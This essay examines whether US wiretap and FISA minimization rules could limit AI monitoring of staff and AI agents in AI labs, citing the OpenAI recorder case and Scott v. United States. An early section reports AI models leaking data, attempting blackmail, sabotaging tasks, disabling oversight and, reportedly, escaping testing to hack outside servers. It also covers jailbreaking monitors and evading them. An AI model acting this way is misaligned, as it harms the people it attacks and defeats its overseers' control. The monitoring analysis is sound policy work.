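# Surveillance-law minimization rules as a model for AI monitoring inside AI labs

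## What are minimization rules, and why might an AI lab need them?

Minimization rules are the part of US surveillance law that limits what investigators may do with communications they lawfully intercept but do not need. Police with a valid wiretap on a suspected drug dealer's phone will also hear the suspect's relatives, friends and dentist. The rules govern when police should stop listening, how long they may keep the recordings, who may search the recordings and who else may learn their contents. Congress wrote such rules for criminal wiretaps in 1968 and for foreign intelligence in 1978.

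AI labs, the companies that build the most capable AI models, now face a similar problem internally. They increasingly use AI to monitor their employees and their AI agents, which are systems that carry out multi-step work with their own access to tools and data. An AI monitor reads this activity and decides whether to flag it for a human reviewer, who has the authority to look at flagged material. The monitor can read far more than any security team could, and most of what it reads will be harmless and some of it very private.

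### What a lab wants to prevent

A lab's most valuable possession is its models' weights, the numbers set during training that determine how a model responds. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough hardware can run the model. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), weights that companies keep private attract attackers ranging from amateur hackers to nation-states, and a thief would escape the reputational, legal and commercial pressures that push companies to deploy models safely. As of December 2025 there was no confirmed public case of weight theft, so the concern is based more on the harm a theft could do than on past thefts.

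Research secrets have been stolen before. The *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026) describes several cases, including that of a Google employee whom US prosecutors charged with taking AI trade secrets to start his own company in China. He was convicted, according to *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026). Prosecutors now allege that an OpenAI employee who planted a recording device also uploaded files to Dropbox and photographed confidential ones (Moon, 2026, *OpenAI employee who secretly recorded meetings allegedly affiliated with the Saudi government*). An AI monitor might well catch the upload, but it would not detect the recorder or the camera.

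Sabotage is the other fear. The TrojAI report repeats a Chinese press account of an intern who allegedly spoiled a company's model training by altering its code, though few details are public. *AI Integrity* (2026), which concerns hidden tampering with AI models, rates insider threats as moderately likely. The possible culprits include junior engineers, who handle training data and weights directly, and executives, who can often override security controls. Executives might use that power to give a model a secret loyalty, a hidden disposition to serve a particular person or group. They would also normally decide how a monitoring system works, which creates a conflict of interest. The same kinds of access would let someone doctor the safety tests that a lab relies on before it releases a model.

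All of these are insider threats, meaning harm that someone does with access the organisation legitimately gave them. An AI model can be an insider too. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (2026) includes the risks that a model tries to smuggle out its own weights or sabotages its successor's training. In *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk*, Pistillo, Stix and colleagues (2026) reduce insider risk to two elements, authorised access and a damaging action, whether or not anybody intended the damage. An AI model can meet both conditions. They wrote about government agencies, but a lab's coding agent has much the same kind of access. They note that models in research settings have covertly leaked information, attempted blackmail, sabotaged tasks and tried to disable the systems that oversee them. They also caution that behaviour in a contrived test may not appear in real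 use.

A month later, in July 2026, Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models, detected an autonomous attack on its infrastructure, and within days OpenAI revealed that its models were responsible. According to International Business Times' *OpenAI's Models Were Already Breaking Rules* (2026), the agents ran code on 41 Hugging Face production servers and broke into OpenAI's own systems, where they reached hundreds of stored secrets (a term that usually means passwords and access keys). *Internal Models Escape OpenAI and Anthropic* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) describes models at both companies that got out of internal testing and hacked other firms. A lab therefore has reason to monitor its models as well as its staff.

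### Why a lab could now review everything

Until recently, employees had some privacy because they produced too much activity for other people to review. In an imaginary lab of 2,000 people who each produce 300 messages, commands and file transfers a day, reading all 600,000 items at 20 seconds apiece would take about 3,300 hours every day, the work of more than 400 full-time readers. Each reader would also see a lot of secret material, and so would become another potential insider threat. A lab with only human reviewers has to review a sample, or wait until something has gone wrong.

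In *Access to powerful AI might make computer security radically easier* (2024), Buck Shlegeris of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research argued that powerful AI removes this constraint. He points out that defenders will have powerful AI too, at the time when people who worry about weight theft tend to assume security will be extremely hard. The usual hope is that AI will find and fix software flaws, but he is more interested in security policies that are unworkable with human labour, either because they take too many hours or because nobody can monitor the people who enforce them. He concentrates on insiders because most outside attackers must first gain the means to impersonate one.

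Under his monitoring proposal, roughly, an AI sees each command an employee types into a work computer before it runs, along with the surrounding context, and judges how suspicious it is. If the command looks very suspicious, the AI blocks it and alerts someone else at the company. If it looks only somewhat suspicious, the AI lets it run and flags it for later review without telling the employee. Some companies already require a second person to approve sensitive actions. Shlegeris expects abundant AI labour to extend that kind of check to every action, with fewer false alarms and fewer misses.

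He adds three other techniques. AI could investigate the alerts from existing security tools, most of which get too little attention. It could write very detailed permissions, so that each employee can reach only what the job requires. And it could perform dangerous tasks itself when employees ask in plain English, so that they no longer hold the access needed to do harm. Restricting access matters for privacy because a lab that gives fewer people access to the weights has less need to read what everyone writes.

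This could fail in several ways. A monitor can check only what the lab records, and an employee who knows that one program is monitored may switch to another. An insider might also jailbreak the monitor by tricking it with carefully worded text. Shlegeris thinks insiders would struggle to refine such tricks, because the company can catch and fire them on the first attempt. He also suggests not showing an investigating AI any text that a suspect could have written freely. His reason is security, but this would also help privacy because the monitor would read less.

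The argument assumes that the monitoring AI is trustworthy. Shlegeris sets aside the possibility that it secretly works against the lab, and says that readers worried about agents can replace "humans" with "untrusted models" throughout. He thinks it should be possible to drastically cut the risk of insiders stealing large amounts of data, but he is "very unsure" whether the techniques would radically reduce overall security risk. Even if only the narrower claim is true, the privacy problem arises, because once a lab can easily review everything, the expense of review no longer protects people's privacy.

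### What the monitor reads along the way

Shlegeris's example involves computer commands, which rarely reveal much about the person typing them. But secrets also leak through email, chat and shared documents, so a lab trying to prevent leaks will be tempted to monitor those too.

Suppose an engineer emails a compressed file to an outside address. The monitor has to open the file and read the email to tell whether the file contains holiday photographs or training code. It also reads the engineer's note to a manager about cancer treatment, an angry exchange with a colleague about bonuses, and a draft complaint to a regulator about skipped safety tests. The lab needs to know about the file if it contains code, but has no security reason to know about the illness or the pay dispute. The complaint is harder to judge because it would give confidential information to an outsider, which makes it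 look like a leak.

Exempting personal messages from the monitor would not solve this, since a thief could mark the stolen file "personal". But reading everything, with no limits on how the messages are used, harms the lab as well as the engineer. Staff who expect managers to see every word may stop writing down their doubts about safety. The monitor's records also become worth stealing, because they put flagged secrets next to the debts, illnesses and grievances that a foreign intelligence recruiter would look for. If the lab can't avoid reading the messages, it can still choose what to do with them.

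### The four stages of minimization

The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA), in Title 50 of the U.S. Code, defines minimization procedures. They must be specific and "reasonably designed in light of the purpose and technique of the particular surveillance". They must minimize the acquisition and retention of non-public information about Americans who have not consented, and prohibit its dissemination, so far as the need for foreign intelligence allows. An agency may name an American in a report if the name is necessary to understand the intelligence, and it may keep evidence of a crime for law enforcement. Under these rules, whether an intrusion is allowed depends on its purpose, so a lab that wanted to copy them would first have to write down what its monitor is for.

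The limits apply at four stages, each of which has a counterpart in the engineer's afternoon:

- Collection is the capture of a message, file, command or log entry, whether or not anyone reads it. The lab decides here whether the monitor covers the channel where staff discuss medical leave.
- Retention means keeping the material in any form that someone can retrieve, including summaries and model logs. If the monitor clears the message about cancer treatment but its log still holds a one-line summary, the lab has retained the diagnosis.
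- A query is a search of material already collected, usually for a named person. A manager who asks for everything the engineer wrote about bonuses is making one.
- Disclosure, which FISA calls dissemination, means passing information to anyone outside the group authorised to monitor. It happens when the security team forwards the draft complaint to the executive it criticises.

*Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act*, a public explainer from the US intelligence agencies, describes how the stages fit together under Section 702, the part of FISA that allowed warrantless collection aimed at foreigners abroad. Technical filters limit collection to messages to or from a target. The results go into databases open only to staff with the right training and a need to know. With limited exceptions, agencies may keep unreviewed material for only five years. Separate court-approved procedures govern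 searches. Section 702 lapsed on 12 June 2026, but collection continued under a court approval from March 2026.

The explainer also describes incidental collection, the capture of a protected person's communications because that person dealt with a lawful target. The standard case is an American who emails a foreign target. The idea fits a lab imperfectly because surveillance law starts with a target and treats everybody else as a bystander, whereas a monitor of the kind Shlegeris describes starts with the whole staff, nearly all of whom have done nothing to attract suspicion. The bystanders in the strict sense would be outsiders who write to staff, such as a spouse, a doctor or a lawyer.

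### Title III and FISA

Most American experience with minimization comes from two statutes. The first, Title III of a 1968 crime act, governs wiretaps in criminal investigations. In the U.S. Supreme Court's *Scott et al. v. United States* (1978), Justice Rehnquist described its aim as giving police the tools to fight crime "without unnecessarily infringing upon the right of individual privacy". To get a wiretap order, investigators must persuade a judge that there is probable cause to believe someone has committed, is committing or is about to commit a particular listed offence. The order lasts at most thirty days, and investigators must apply again to continue.

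FISA, passed in 1978, governs surveillance inside the United States for foreign intelligence. The usual targets are foreign governments, terrorist groups and the people who work for them. An investigation may run for years without leading to a trial. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court (the FISA court) approves the surveillance and its minimization procedures, mostly in secret.

The statutes also differ in when their limits apply. Title III mainly limits interception itself, when investigators should avoid capturing calls unrelated to the crime. FISA allows broader collection and relies more on later limits on keeping, searching and sharing. An AI monitor that must read a message before judging it looks more like the FISA case.

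### Whom the rules bind

An AI lab that monitors its own staff may copy minimization rules, but neither statute requires it to. Every Title III order must contain a minimization provision, and the people who carry out the order are government personnel or contractors supervised by an investigator (U.S. Code, *Procedure for interception of wire, oral, or electronic communications*). The Attorney General adopts FISA's procedures, which bind the agencies that collect the information. *Balancing Safety and Privacy* (de Mello Barreto, 2025) explains that the Fourth Amendment's ban on unreasonable searches also applies only to the government, unless officials encourage or take part in a private search enough to make it their own. Separate privacy and employment laws do apply to private companies.

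De Mello Barreto has sketched something similar for government-mandated monitoring of AI companies' customers. Automated systems would scan only for predefined signs of catastrophic misuse, such as attempts to build biological weapons. Companies would not hand over unflagged conversations in bulk, and would delete what they collected after a set period unless a warrant required them to keep it. Police could not use the data for unrelated purposes, and independent boards would check that the system did not expand beyond its original scope. He presents these safeguards as speculative and says that such extensive ones may prove unnecessary. Customers can also take their business elsewhere, while an employee who objects to the monitor may have to resign to escape it.

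## How do AI companies monitor their own employees today?

The public knows little about how AI companies monitor their staff. Most of the evidence comes from one criminal case and from press reports that rely on unnamed sources. Much of it concerns OpenAI, perhaps because journalists cover that company the most. Employers in general monitor their staff heavily. *Employee Monitoring and Your New AI Supervisor* (Arnet, 2026) reports that almost 80% of US firms use some kind of monitoring software and that 55% monitor the tone and content of calls or emails. Labs also monitor their AI agents, which raises separate questions.

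### OpenAI's search for leakers

In February 2026 the technology news site The Information reported that OpenAI uses a "special version" of ChatGPT to find employees who leak to the press. The report relies on one unnamed person familiar with the matter. According to The Decoder's summary, *OpenAI reportedly uses a "special version" of ChatGPT*, when a news article about OpenAI's internal affairs appears, the security team gives it to the model, which has access to internal documents and employees' Slack and email messages. The model looks for files or channels that contain the published information and shows who had access to them. It is unclear whether OpenAI has caught anyone this way.

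Having access to a document is weak evidence of leaking it. Suppose an article quotes a planning document that 400 employees can open and repeats a remark from a Slack channel with 60 members. If 25 people had access to both, comparing the access lists narrows the suspects to those 25. But if only one person talked to the journalist, at least 24 of them are innocent, and all 25 may be, since the leaker could have heard the remark over lunch. The obvious next step is to read their messages, which is much more intrusive than checking who could open a file. It is also unclear whether OpenAI takes that step and who would have to approve it.

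In surveillance law, an analyst who runs a query usually starts with a name and looks for messages. OpenAI's security team reportedly starts with the text of an article containing leaked information and looks for names, searching the messages of people whom nobody suspects. This is more limited than the continuous monitoring that Shlegeris proposed, because the search begins with an actual leak. But it would work equally well whether the article revealed a launch date, a technical secret or a safety problem that managers had ignored.

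The tool may not have required much new engineering. The Decoder notes that OpenAI engineers had recently presented an internal AI agent that lets employees analyse company data in plain language, drawing on Slack messages, Google Docs and other records. It suggests that this agent could also be used to search for leaks, though nobody has confirmed the link. If the agent is used this way, the office assistant and the investigative tool differ mainly in who uses them and what they ask, so a lab could acquire an investigative tool without deciding to build one.

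### The recording device in the conference room

On 30 September 2026, OpenAI staff found an audio recorder hidden in toilet paper and plugged into the back of a television in an executive conference room in San Francisco. On 9 October, federal agents arrested Abdulrahman Alfozan, a 35-year-old Saudi national who had worked at OpenAI as an engineer since July 2025. Prosecutors charged him with using, or trying to use, a device to intercept spoken conversations. The charge falls under the federal Wiretap Act, also called Title III, which limits police wiretaps and makes private bugging a crime. The maximum sentence is five years. He has not been tried and is presumed innocent.

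According to the Department of Justice's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026), meetings in the room often covered proprietary research, product plans and dealings with governments, and Alfozan had no authority to attend them. Gioino's *FBI says an OpenAI engineer used his wife's AI chatbot* (2026), which describes an FBI agent's affidavit, reports that about six weeks before the recorder appeared, Alfozan allegedly asked an AI agent that OpenAI provides to its staff which meeting rooms held six or more people and where the company usually met external partners. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Employee Charged Over Hidden Recording Device* (2026), citing the BBC, dates the questions from 17 August to 16 September.

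The affidavit also describes a chatbot account linked to Alfozan's wife. Between 24 and 30 September, someone used that account to ask for help building a continuous audio recorder, encrypting its memory card and adding live listening. Some of the prompts allegedly concerned the recorder's MAC address, a hardware identifier that is normally unique to one device. If so, those prompts connect the account to the recorder that OpenAI found and are stronger evidence than the general questions about meeting rooms. Prosecutors have not charged his wife.

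The rest of the evidence comes mainly from cameras. OpenAI had no camera in the conference room when the recorder was placed there, but other cameras in the building showed Alfozan nearby. Gioino reports that he was there on ten different days in September, whereas ABC News' *Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room* (2026), an Associated Press story, reports "a half-dozen occasions". OpenAI then put a camera in the room, and on 5 October it filmed him checking behind the television. The same day, security staff opened a bag he had left in a printer room. They found his wallet, his identification and a second recording board, which they removed.

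It is still unknown whether the recorder captured any conversation. OpenAI copied the memory card but could not recover or decrypt any of its files.

#### What AI contributed

People found the recorder. OpenAI told the Associated Press that it then "used our models to understand the device and where it had come from", and that this identified the employee who had planted it. It did not say which records the models processed, or how much they added to what a person could have learned from the camera footage. The claim is plausible, since a model could quickly compare door logs, footage and technical details of the device, but its only source is OpenAI, which sells such models.

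An AI monitor of the kind Shlegeris describes might have raised the alarm earlier, but that is far from certain. Gioino asked OpenAI whether anything had alerted it to Alfozan's questions before the discovery, and the company had not replied when she published. The questions would have been hard to flag at the time, because someone arranging a meeting with visitors also wants to know which rooms are large enough and who is using them. A monitor might have noticed that only executives and their assistants could reserve this room, or that Alfozan repeatedly asked about senior staff. The chatbot prompts were much more suspicious, but they came from a non-work account, which an employer can't normally see.

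An AI lab is an unusual employer in this respect because its staff and their families may use its products at home. Neither the Justice Department nor OpenAI has publicly identified the chatbot in this case. If it was ChatGPT, OpenAI held an engineer's questions at work as his employer and his wife's questions at home as her service provider. Its security team would have a strong reason to want both. But his wife never agreed to workplace monitoring, and a lab that searched customer accounts whenever it suspected an employee would be extending that monitoring to the employee's whole household.

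#### The defence and the question of motive

Alfozan's lawyer, William Pernik, told the BBC that the allegations "appear wholly out of character for him". He promised to investigate what had happened and who was responsible, and asked the public to withhold judgment. The FBI had pointed to one-way tickets to Saudi Arabia for Alfozan, his wife and another relative. Forlini (2026) reports in *Lawyer of arrested OpenAI engineer says allegations are 'wholly out of character'* that the defence answered that Alfozan's ticket was "prepaid", that the arrest came as a surprise and that he was proud to work at OpenAI.

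A magistrate judge agreed on 24 November to release Alfozan on a $1 million bond. The defence argued that prosecutors had admitted finding no new evidence that he was stealing trade secrets or acting as a Saudi agent, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bugging Case* (2026). Prosecutors objected that the defence was treating an unfinished investigation as complete. The judge cited insufficient evidence of spying for the Saudi government, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Saudi ex-OpenAI engineer granted bail in alleged spying case*. The next day, prosecutors asked the court to revoke his release, citing his extensive communications with Saudi officials. That hearing was set for 3 December, according to KQED's *Federal Prosecutors Want to Revoke Release of Alleged OpenAI Spy*.

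The public evidence about who planted the recorder is therefore much stronger than the evidence about why. Prosecutors have also alleged that Alfozan used OpenAI's internal AI tool to look for documents about executives visiting Saudi Arabia, and that he was in regular contact with a Saudi royal who wanted to recruit him for an AI venture. Both allegations look sinister alongside a hidden recorder, but without it they could describe a Saudi engineer interested in his own country and with a job offer. A monitor that flagged such contacts without other evidence would put employees under suspicion largely because of where they come from.

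### The case for more monitoring

*OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years, sources say* (2026), a Reuters story published by AsiaOne, reports that the discovery of the recorder did not surprise a number of former OpenAI employees. Five people familiar with the matter told Reuters that some staff had complained about security since before ChatGPT launched in late 2022. The complaints reached senior leaders and the board. Some who complained concluded that management cared more about keeping pace with Google and Anthropic than about security, and argued that foreign governments could obtain sensitive information relatively easily.

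Their complaints were largely about access. OpenAI kept most of its code in a single repository, so anyone who could read the code could also see details of projects unrelated to their work. It kept much of its research documentation on Slack and the code-hosting site GitHub. The repository's size and complexity may have deterred some thieves, but AI agents can now sift through it for thieves as well as for security teams, so labs can no longer rely on that complexity for protection.

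OpenAI disputes part of this account. It told Reuters that much of its most sensitive work sits in separate repositories with strict access controls, and that the shared repository does not contain the model weights. Its spokesperson, Elana Widmann, said recent actions showed the security programme "doing its job". OpenAI and one of the five sources also said the company has restricted access to sensitive work. According to unnamed sources, the executive Thibault Sottiaux now leads an effort to secure internal systems and moved a quarter of OpenAI's production engineers to security infrastructure in August. If that date is right, the effort began before anyone found the recorder.

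These claims have more support than the report about leak searches. They come from five people instead of one, and OpenAI accepts in its reply that the shared repository exists, though it disputes what is in it. Will DePue, a former researcher, has also made the broader criticism under his own name, writing that AI leaders "can't sacrifice velocity for security".

The Reuters story is a good argument for better security, but only a partial one for reading employees' messages. If too many people can open too many files, a lab should first restrict access, which it can do without reducing anyone's privacy. Shlegeris's proposal for detailed permissions would do this. OpenAI could also have stopped the internal AI agent in the Alfozan case from answering questions about executives' meetings unless the person asking had a reason to know. Monitoring is easier to justify for people who still need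 sensitive access after these changes.

### Workplace data collected for other reasons

Companies also record their employees' work for reasons unrelated to security. In April 2026, Meta began extensive monitoring of employees' computer activity to help train AI agents, according to Arnet. This activity is useful for training because people at work produce many examples of the tasks that an agent needs to learn. Employees kept objecting, and Meta added some constraints, including 30-minute breaks from the monitoring. Arnet's short philosophical commentary does not specify which activity Meta recorded or who could look at it.

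The right limits on monitoring depend on its purpose. A company that wants to teach an agent how people fill in spreadsheets has little need for employees' names and could remove them at the start, but a security team has to know who copied a file. A training project loses only a little data if monitoring pauses for half an hour, whereas a thief would wait for a pause in security monitoring. A lab therefore could not justify a security monitor by pointing to the limits that Meta's employees won.

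The larger danger is that a company collects data for one purpose and then uses it for another. Recordings of screens or commands would help a security team investigate a leak or a manager find out who works slowly. Arnet does not report that Meta used its data for either purpose. But a company would be strongly tempted to do so after a serious theft, when the recordings already existed and the only obstacle was a promise about training. Training data is also harder to delete, because a model that has learned from a recording may still reproduce parts of it after the company erases the recording.

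Arnet considers several defences of workplace monitoring. One is that employees who dislike it can leave, but this can be unrealistic when the job market is slow or monitoring has spread throughout an industry. Another is that the employer owns the computers, but Arnet replies that employees often can't do their jobs without them. He concludes that higher productivity doesn't justify overriding people's dignity, and that heavier intrusions need stronger justifications. By that standard, preventing the theft of a dangerous model is a better reason for monitoring than collecting training data, but a lab would still have to show that its monitoring makes theft less likely.

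*Anthropic Debuts Tool for Your Boss to Spy on Your Claude Chats* (Wilkins, 2026) describes Smart Reports, an Anthropic feature that lets managers generate summaries of how a team uses Claude and what work the team gets done. Managers can also sort the work by cost and output. Smart Reports is a product for customers, and it does not show that Anthropic monitors its own staff in the same way.

Anthropic says the system anonymises the sessions. Wilkins, whose article is openly hostile to the feature, doubts that this will protect people, because common language models were enough to identify people in an earlier set of Anthropic's "anonymized" data. His doubt is especially reasonable for small teams. If only one of four colleagues handles payroll, a summary that mentions payroll questions identifies that person even without a name. If the same person has asked Claude about a medical condition,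 the summary could reveal that to a manager who would never have opened the original chat.

### Retention, access and notice

The Alfozan case gives a rough minimum for how long OpenAI keeps logs of employees' questions to its internal agent. His alleged questions began on 17 August, and investigators had no known reason to look for them before staff found the recorder on 30 September, so the logs must have lasted at least six weeks. OpenAI may keep them for much longer. A very short retention period would have protected other employees' harmless questions but destroyed evidence in this case.

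Who sees the monitoring data depends on its purpose. OpenAI's security team reportedly runs the leak searches, while Smart Reports are for managers. In the Alfozan case, OpenAI also passed its findings to the FBI, which is a disclosure in minimization terms. FISA's rules let agencies keep and share evidence of a crime, so a lab that copied them could have made the same referral. It is harder to decide what else the referral should include, such as the wife's prompts or the names of other people who had asked about the room.

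As for notice, Meta's employees knew enough about the monitoring to object to it, and their objections led to a limit. The public learned of OpenAI's leak searches from an unnamed source, and it is unclear what the company had told its staff. Saying little can help security, because a leaker who knows that investigators compare access lists can leak only information that hundreds of people have seen. But employees who learn about monitoring from the news may assume that it goes further than it does, especially at a company that was also defending its dismissal of three safety researchers that October, as Bot Mutiny notes. A lab could tell staff that it searches their messages after a leak, and say who approves the search and when it deletes the results, without explaining how to avoid getting caught.

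## How do wiretap rules limit what investigators hear?

Police who tap a phone under Title III need a judge's approval beforehand, and the people named in the order are told about the wiretap afterwards. While the wiretap runs, police must try to avoid hearing conversations unrelated to the crime. Courts have struggled to say what that duty requires, and officers often face few consequences for ignoring it.

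### From application to notice

To wiretap a phone, investigators need the Attorney General or a designated official to authorise an application to a judge (in a state case, the main local prosecutor does this). According to *The Minimization Requirement After United States v. Scott*, a 1979 law review note, the judge must then find probable cause to suspect someone of a listed crime, and to believe that the wiretap will pick up communications about that crime and that the phone line is connected with the crime or the suspect. The judge must also find that ordinary methods, such as following the suspect, have failed or look too dangerous or unlikely to work.

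A lab could easily copy the last requirement. Its security team would have to check access logs before reading anyone's messages and explain in writing why the logs were not enough. But approval protects people only if the approver sometimes refuses. According to the California Department of Justice's *Electronic Interceptions Report*, the state's courts received 317 wiretap applications in 2025 and approved all of them. The department says this is because prosecutors apply only after deciding that a wiretap is necessary and legally justified. That may be true, but the figure would be the same if judges approved every application regardless of its merits.

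The judge's order names the suspect, if known, as well as the line, the crime, the type of communication and the agency that will listen. Extensions can keep an order in force well past the initial thirty days. The Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts' *Wiretap Report 2025* puts the average wiretap at 47 days and the longest federal one at 330. The judge may also require progress reports showing why police still need to listen.

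Section 2518(5) of Title 18 contains the minimization rule. For phone calls, the usual method is spot-checking. An officer listens to the start of a call and, if it is about a child's birthday party, stops listening and recording. A minute or two later the officer briefly listens again, and stops again unless the conversation has turned to drugs. The statute does not mention spot-checking or say how long the pauses should last. The 1979 note found no further guidance in the law's legislative history, which only paraphrased the rule in one sentence.

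Spot-checking fails if the officer can't understand the call. Since 1986, Title III has therefore let police record a conversation in code or a foreign language if no expert is reasonably available at the time, and minimize it as soon as practicable afterwards. An interpreter can then go through the recording and skip the irrelevant parts, much as an officer would on a live call. This is closer to FISA and protects privacy less, because the police already have the whole conversation.

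When the order expires, police must immediately take the recordings to the judge, who seals them. The seal protects the evidence from tampering more than it protects anyone's privacy. Whoever holds the recordings must keep them for ten years, including any irrelevant calls that police should not have recorded. Officers may share what they heard with other investigators when their duties call for it and testify about it in court. If they overhear evidence of a different crime, they need a judge's further approval before using it at trial.

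The judge must also notify the people named in the order, normally within ninety days of the wiretap's end, but can decide whether to notify anyone else whose conversations police intercepted. Someone who merely spoke with a suspect may therefore never find out about the wiretap, and so can't challenge it. A defendant who does find out can ask the court to suppress the recordings, which would bar prosecutors from using them as evidence.

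### A month on Geneva Jenkins's phone

In January 1970, federal agents got an order to tap the phone of Geneva Jenkins in Washington, D.C. They suspected nine people of conspiring to import and distribute narcotics, including Bernis Thurmon, who was living with her. The order required the agents to minimize the interception of unrelated calls and to report to the judge every five days. According to the 1979 note, they recorded all 384 completed calls in full over the next month, although they classed only 40% as drug-related. The investigation led to 22 arrests and 14 indictments.

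The agents knew about the minimization requirement, but the agent in charge testified that their only effective step to limit what they heard was disconnecting the wiretap when they found it was on the wrong line.

The District Court suppressed all the recordings, mainly because the agents had intercepted nearly every call even though most were irrelevant. An appeals court reversed, saying the judge should have considered whether the agents acted reasonably given the purpose of the wiretap and what they knew at the time. The District Court then suppressed the recordings again, holding that the agents had knowingly made no attempt to comply and that this was unreasonable "even if every intercepted call were narcotic-related". The appeals court reversed again after examining the calls itself, because it could not identify any that the agents would clearly have avoided intercepting had they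 made reasonable efforts. The District Court then convicted Thurmon and another defendant, Scott, largely on the basis of the recordings.

In *Scott v. United States* (1978), the U.S. Supreme Court upheld the convictions by a vote of seven to two. Justice Rehnquist wrote that a court should judge agents' actions objectively, based on the facts they knew at the time, rather than by their intentions. Title III governs how a wiretap is "conducted", which he took to mean what agents do, not why they do it. Agents who never try to minimize can therefore comply with the law if an agent who was trying could reasonably have listened to the same calls.

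Rehnquist also declined to treat the share of irrelevant calls as decisive. A short call may end before anyone can tell what it is about, and people planning a crime may speak in code. Police investigating a large conspiracy may need to hear more to learn who belongs to it. If they tap a public telephone because one person places bets on it, they have less excuse for listening to everyone who uses it. In the first days, agents may have to hear everything to learn which kinds of call are innocent, but once they know, it may be unreasonable to keep listening to those calls.

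Many of the irrelevant calls on Jenkins's line were wrong numbers, calls to people who were out, or calls to a recorded weather message that lasted less than 90 seconds. Others were ambiguous or did not fit any pattern. Listening to seven calls between Jenkins and her mother was harder to justify. At least two of the early ones suggested that the mother might know about the conspiracy. In two later calls she said she had something to tell her daughter about the "business" but not over the phone, and in the last one she mentioned that a suspect known as "Reds" had called. None of the seven calls proved relevant to the investigation, but the Court accepted that the agents could reasonably have listened at the time.

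### Did the duty become hollow?

Justice Brennan, joined by Justice Marshall, dissented. He argued that Congress had ordered agents to minimize and that these agents had openly failed to try. The majority had excused them based on a government lawyer's later analysis of the calls, which described judgments the agents had never made. Brennan accepted that even careful agents would sometimes listen to the wrong calls. But he thought agents who had not tried should not benefit from the difficulty of knowing what trying would have achieved.

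He also accused the Court of dismantling Title III's protections one at a time. Four years earlier, in *United States v. Kahn*, the Court had held that an order need not name everyone whose calls police might intercept, partly because minimization would stop agents from seizing every conversation on the line. Now it had weakened the minimization requirement that *Kahn* relied on.

The majority had a point about intentions, because Jenkins lost the same amount of privacy whether the agents were careless or conscientious, so long as they heard the same calls. But Brennan's objection is stronger where agents have to learn which calls are innocent. The Court excused many interceptions because the agents had no chance to work out a category of innocent calls they could ignore. Agents who aren't trying to minimize won't look for such categories, so it is hard to know afterwards whether any existed.

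Even a stricter test might not have changed how officers behave. Passeser (2011), in *Deterring Title III Minimization Violations*, imagines an FBI agent listening for evidence of drug dealing when the suspect describes a fight with his wife. The agent should stop recording. If he keeps recording, a court may suppress the conversation, but that leaves him no worse off than if he had stopped. In an ordinary search, by contrast, an officer who breaks the rules can lose evidence that a proper warrant would have let him use.

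The agent may even gain by breaking the rule. If the suspect testifies, prosecutors may be able to use a suppressed recording to contradict him. They may also be able to use it against someone who was not on the call, since that person's own rights were not violated. Most courts to consider the question would suppress only the conversations that police wrongly recorded, not the whole wiretap. Passeser adds that lawsuits against officers are rarely effective.

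He gives two examples of how lenient courts have been. In a 2008 case, a federal appeals court accepted the government's initial showing that it had minimized reasonably, although agents had minimized only 25.6% of the calls that they should have. That figure does not prove that anyone acted in bad faith, because some of the missed calls may have been ambiguous. A 1986 case is better evidence for his argument. Only two of 111 intercepted conversations were relevant, but the court did not examine whether agents had minimized properly, because a violation would have led only to the suppression of the improperly recorded conversations.

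### A case where minimization failed

Brennan himself expected the objective test to require suppression in some cases, as it did in the Fifth Circuit's *United States v. North* (2013). Federal drug agents had tapped Richard North's phone and believed he was bringing cocaine to Jackson, Mississippi, on 16 May 2009. Texas troopers stopped him for speeding on the way. Officers and dogs searched his vehicle but found no drugs, and the troopers let him go after three hours.

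North then called a female friend. For about fifty minutes he talked about a concert and complained that the police had wrongfully detained and racially profiled him. About an hour into the call, he revealed that he had cocaine hidden in the car and was going back to Houston. An agent at a listening post in Louisiana passed this on, and officers arrested North.

An agent applying for the wiretap had sworn that agents would stop listening when a conversation was not criminal or otherwise related to the investigation, and would then make spot checks. The government said that agents paused eight times during North's call, for a total of six minutes and seventeen seconds, so even by its account they listened to roughly nine-tenths of the call. The Fifth Circuit found no evidence in the record that the pauses had happened, and held that they would not have been enough anyway. It ordered the evidence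 from the call suppressed.

The government had a reasonable argument for listening, since a man who has just got away with hiding cocaine from police dogs might well tell a friend about it. But the judges thought his failure to mention it at the start was just as likely to mean the call had nothing to do with drugs. The friend was also not part of the conspiracy. Appeals courts overturn this kind of finding only for clear error, so the judges must have thought the agents' efforts fell well short.

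This shows that courts still sometimes enforce the duty to minimize. Suppression deprived the government of a confession made during the call. But if North had hung up after fifty minutes, the agents would have heard just as much irrelevant conversation, and prosecutors would have had no confession to lose. Passeser's criticism therefore still applies to most violations. Suppression also did not help the friend, who had lost her privacy without being accused of anything.

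Proper spot-checking might have saved the evidence, because an agent who listened for ten seconds every two minutes could well have heard the conversation turn to cocaine and would then have had good reason to keep listening. The case also suggests that a lab should write specific rules for when its human reviewers must stop reading, and have its software record whether they did. The judges could compare the agents' conduct with a specific sworn promise, and without a record of pauses, the government could not show that it had kept even part of that promise.

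### How much modern wiretaps collect

The agents in *Scott* recorded about 13 calls a day. The busiest federal wiretap that ended in 2025, part of a murder investigation in California, intercepted 298,626 messages in 90 days, or more than 3,300 a day. Most wiretaps are far smaller. According to *Warranted wiretapping*, a summary of the official data by the law firm Zuckerman Spaeder, the average wiretap in 2020 captured just over 5,000 non-incriminating communications, more than twice as many as in 2010.

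Text messages also make live minimization harder. An officer can stop listening halfway through a phone call, but a text arrives complete, and the officer may have read all of it before realising it is irrelevant.

The U.S. Code requires prosecutors to report roughly how often the communications they intercept are incriminating. The national average was 30% in 2007, up from 20% the year before, according to the Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts' *Wiretap Report 2007*. The share varies considerably between individual wiretaps in California's figures for 2025. Police installed nineteen of the first twenty wiretaps that Los Angeles County listed. The incriminating share was below 10% in nine of these and above 50% in five. Together, the nineteen wiretaps intercepted about 134,500 communications, of which roughly 17% were incriminating. They are not a random sample, so the statewide share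 could be quite different.

| California wiretap, 2025 | People intercepted (approx.) | Communications | Incriminating | Reported result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Los Angeles, no. 1 | 111 | 9,995 | 85% | 70 kg of cocaine seized |
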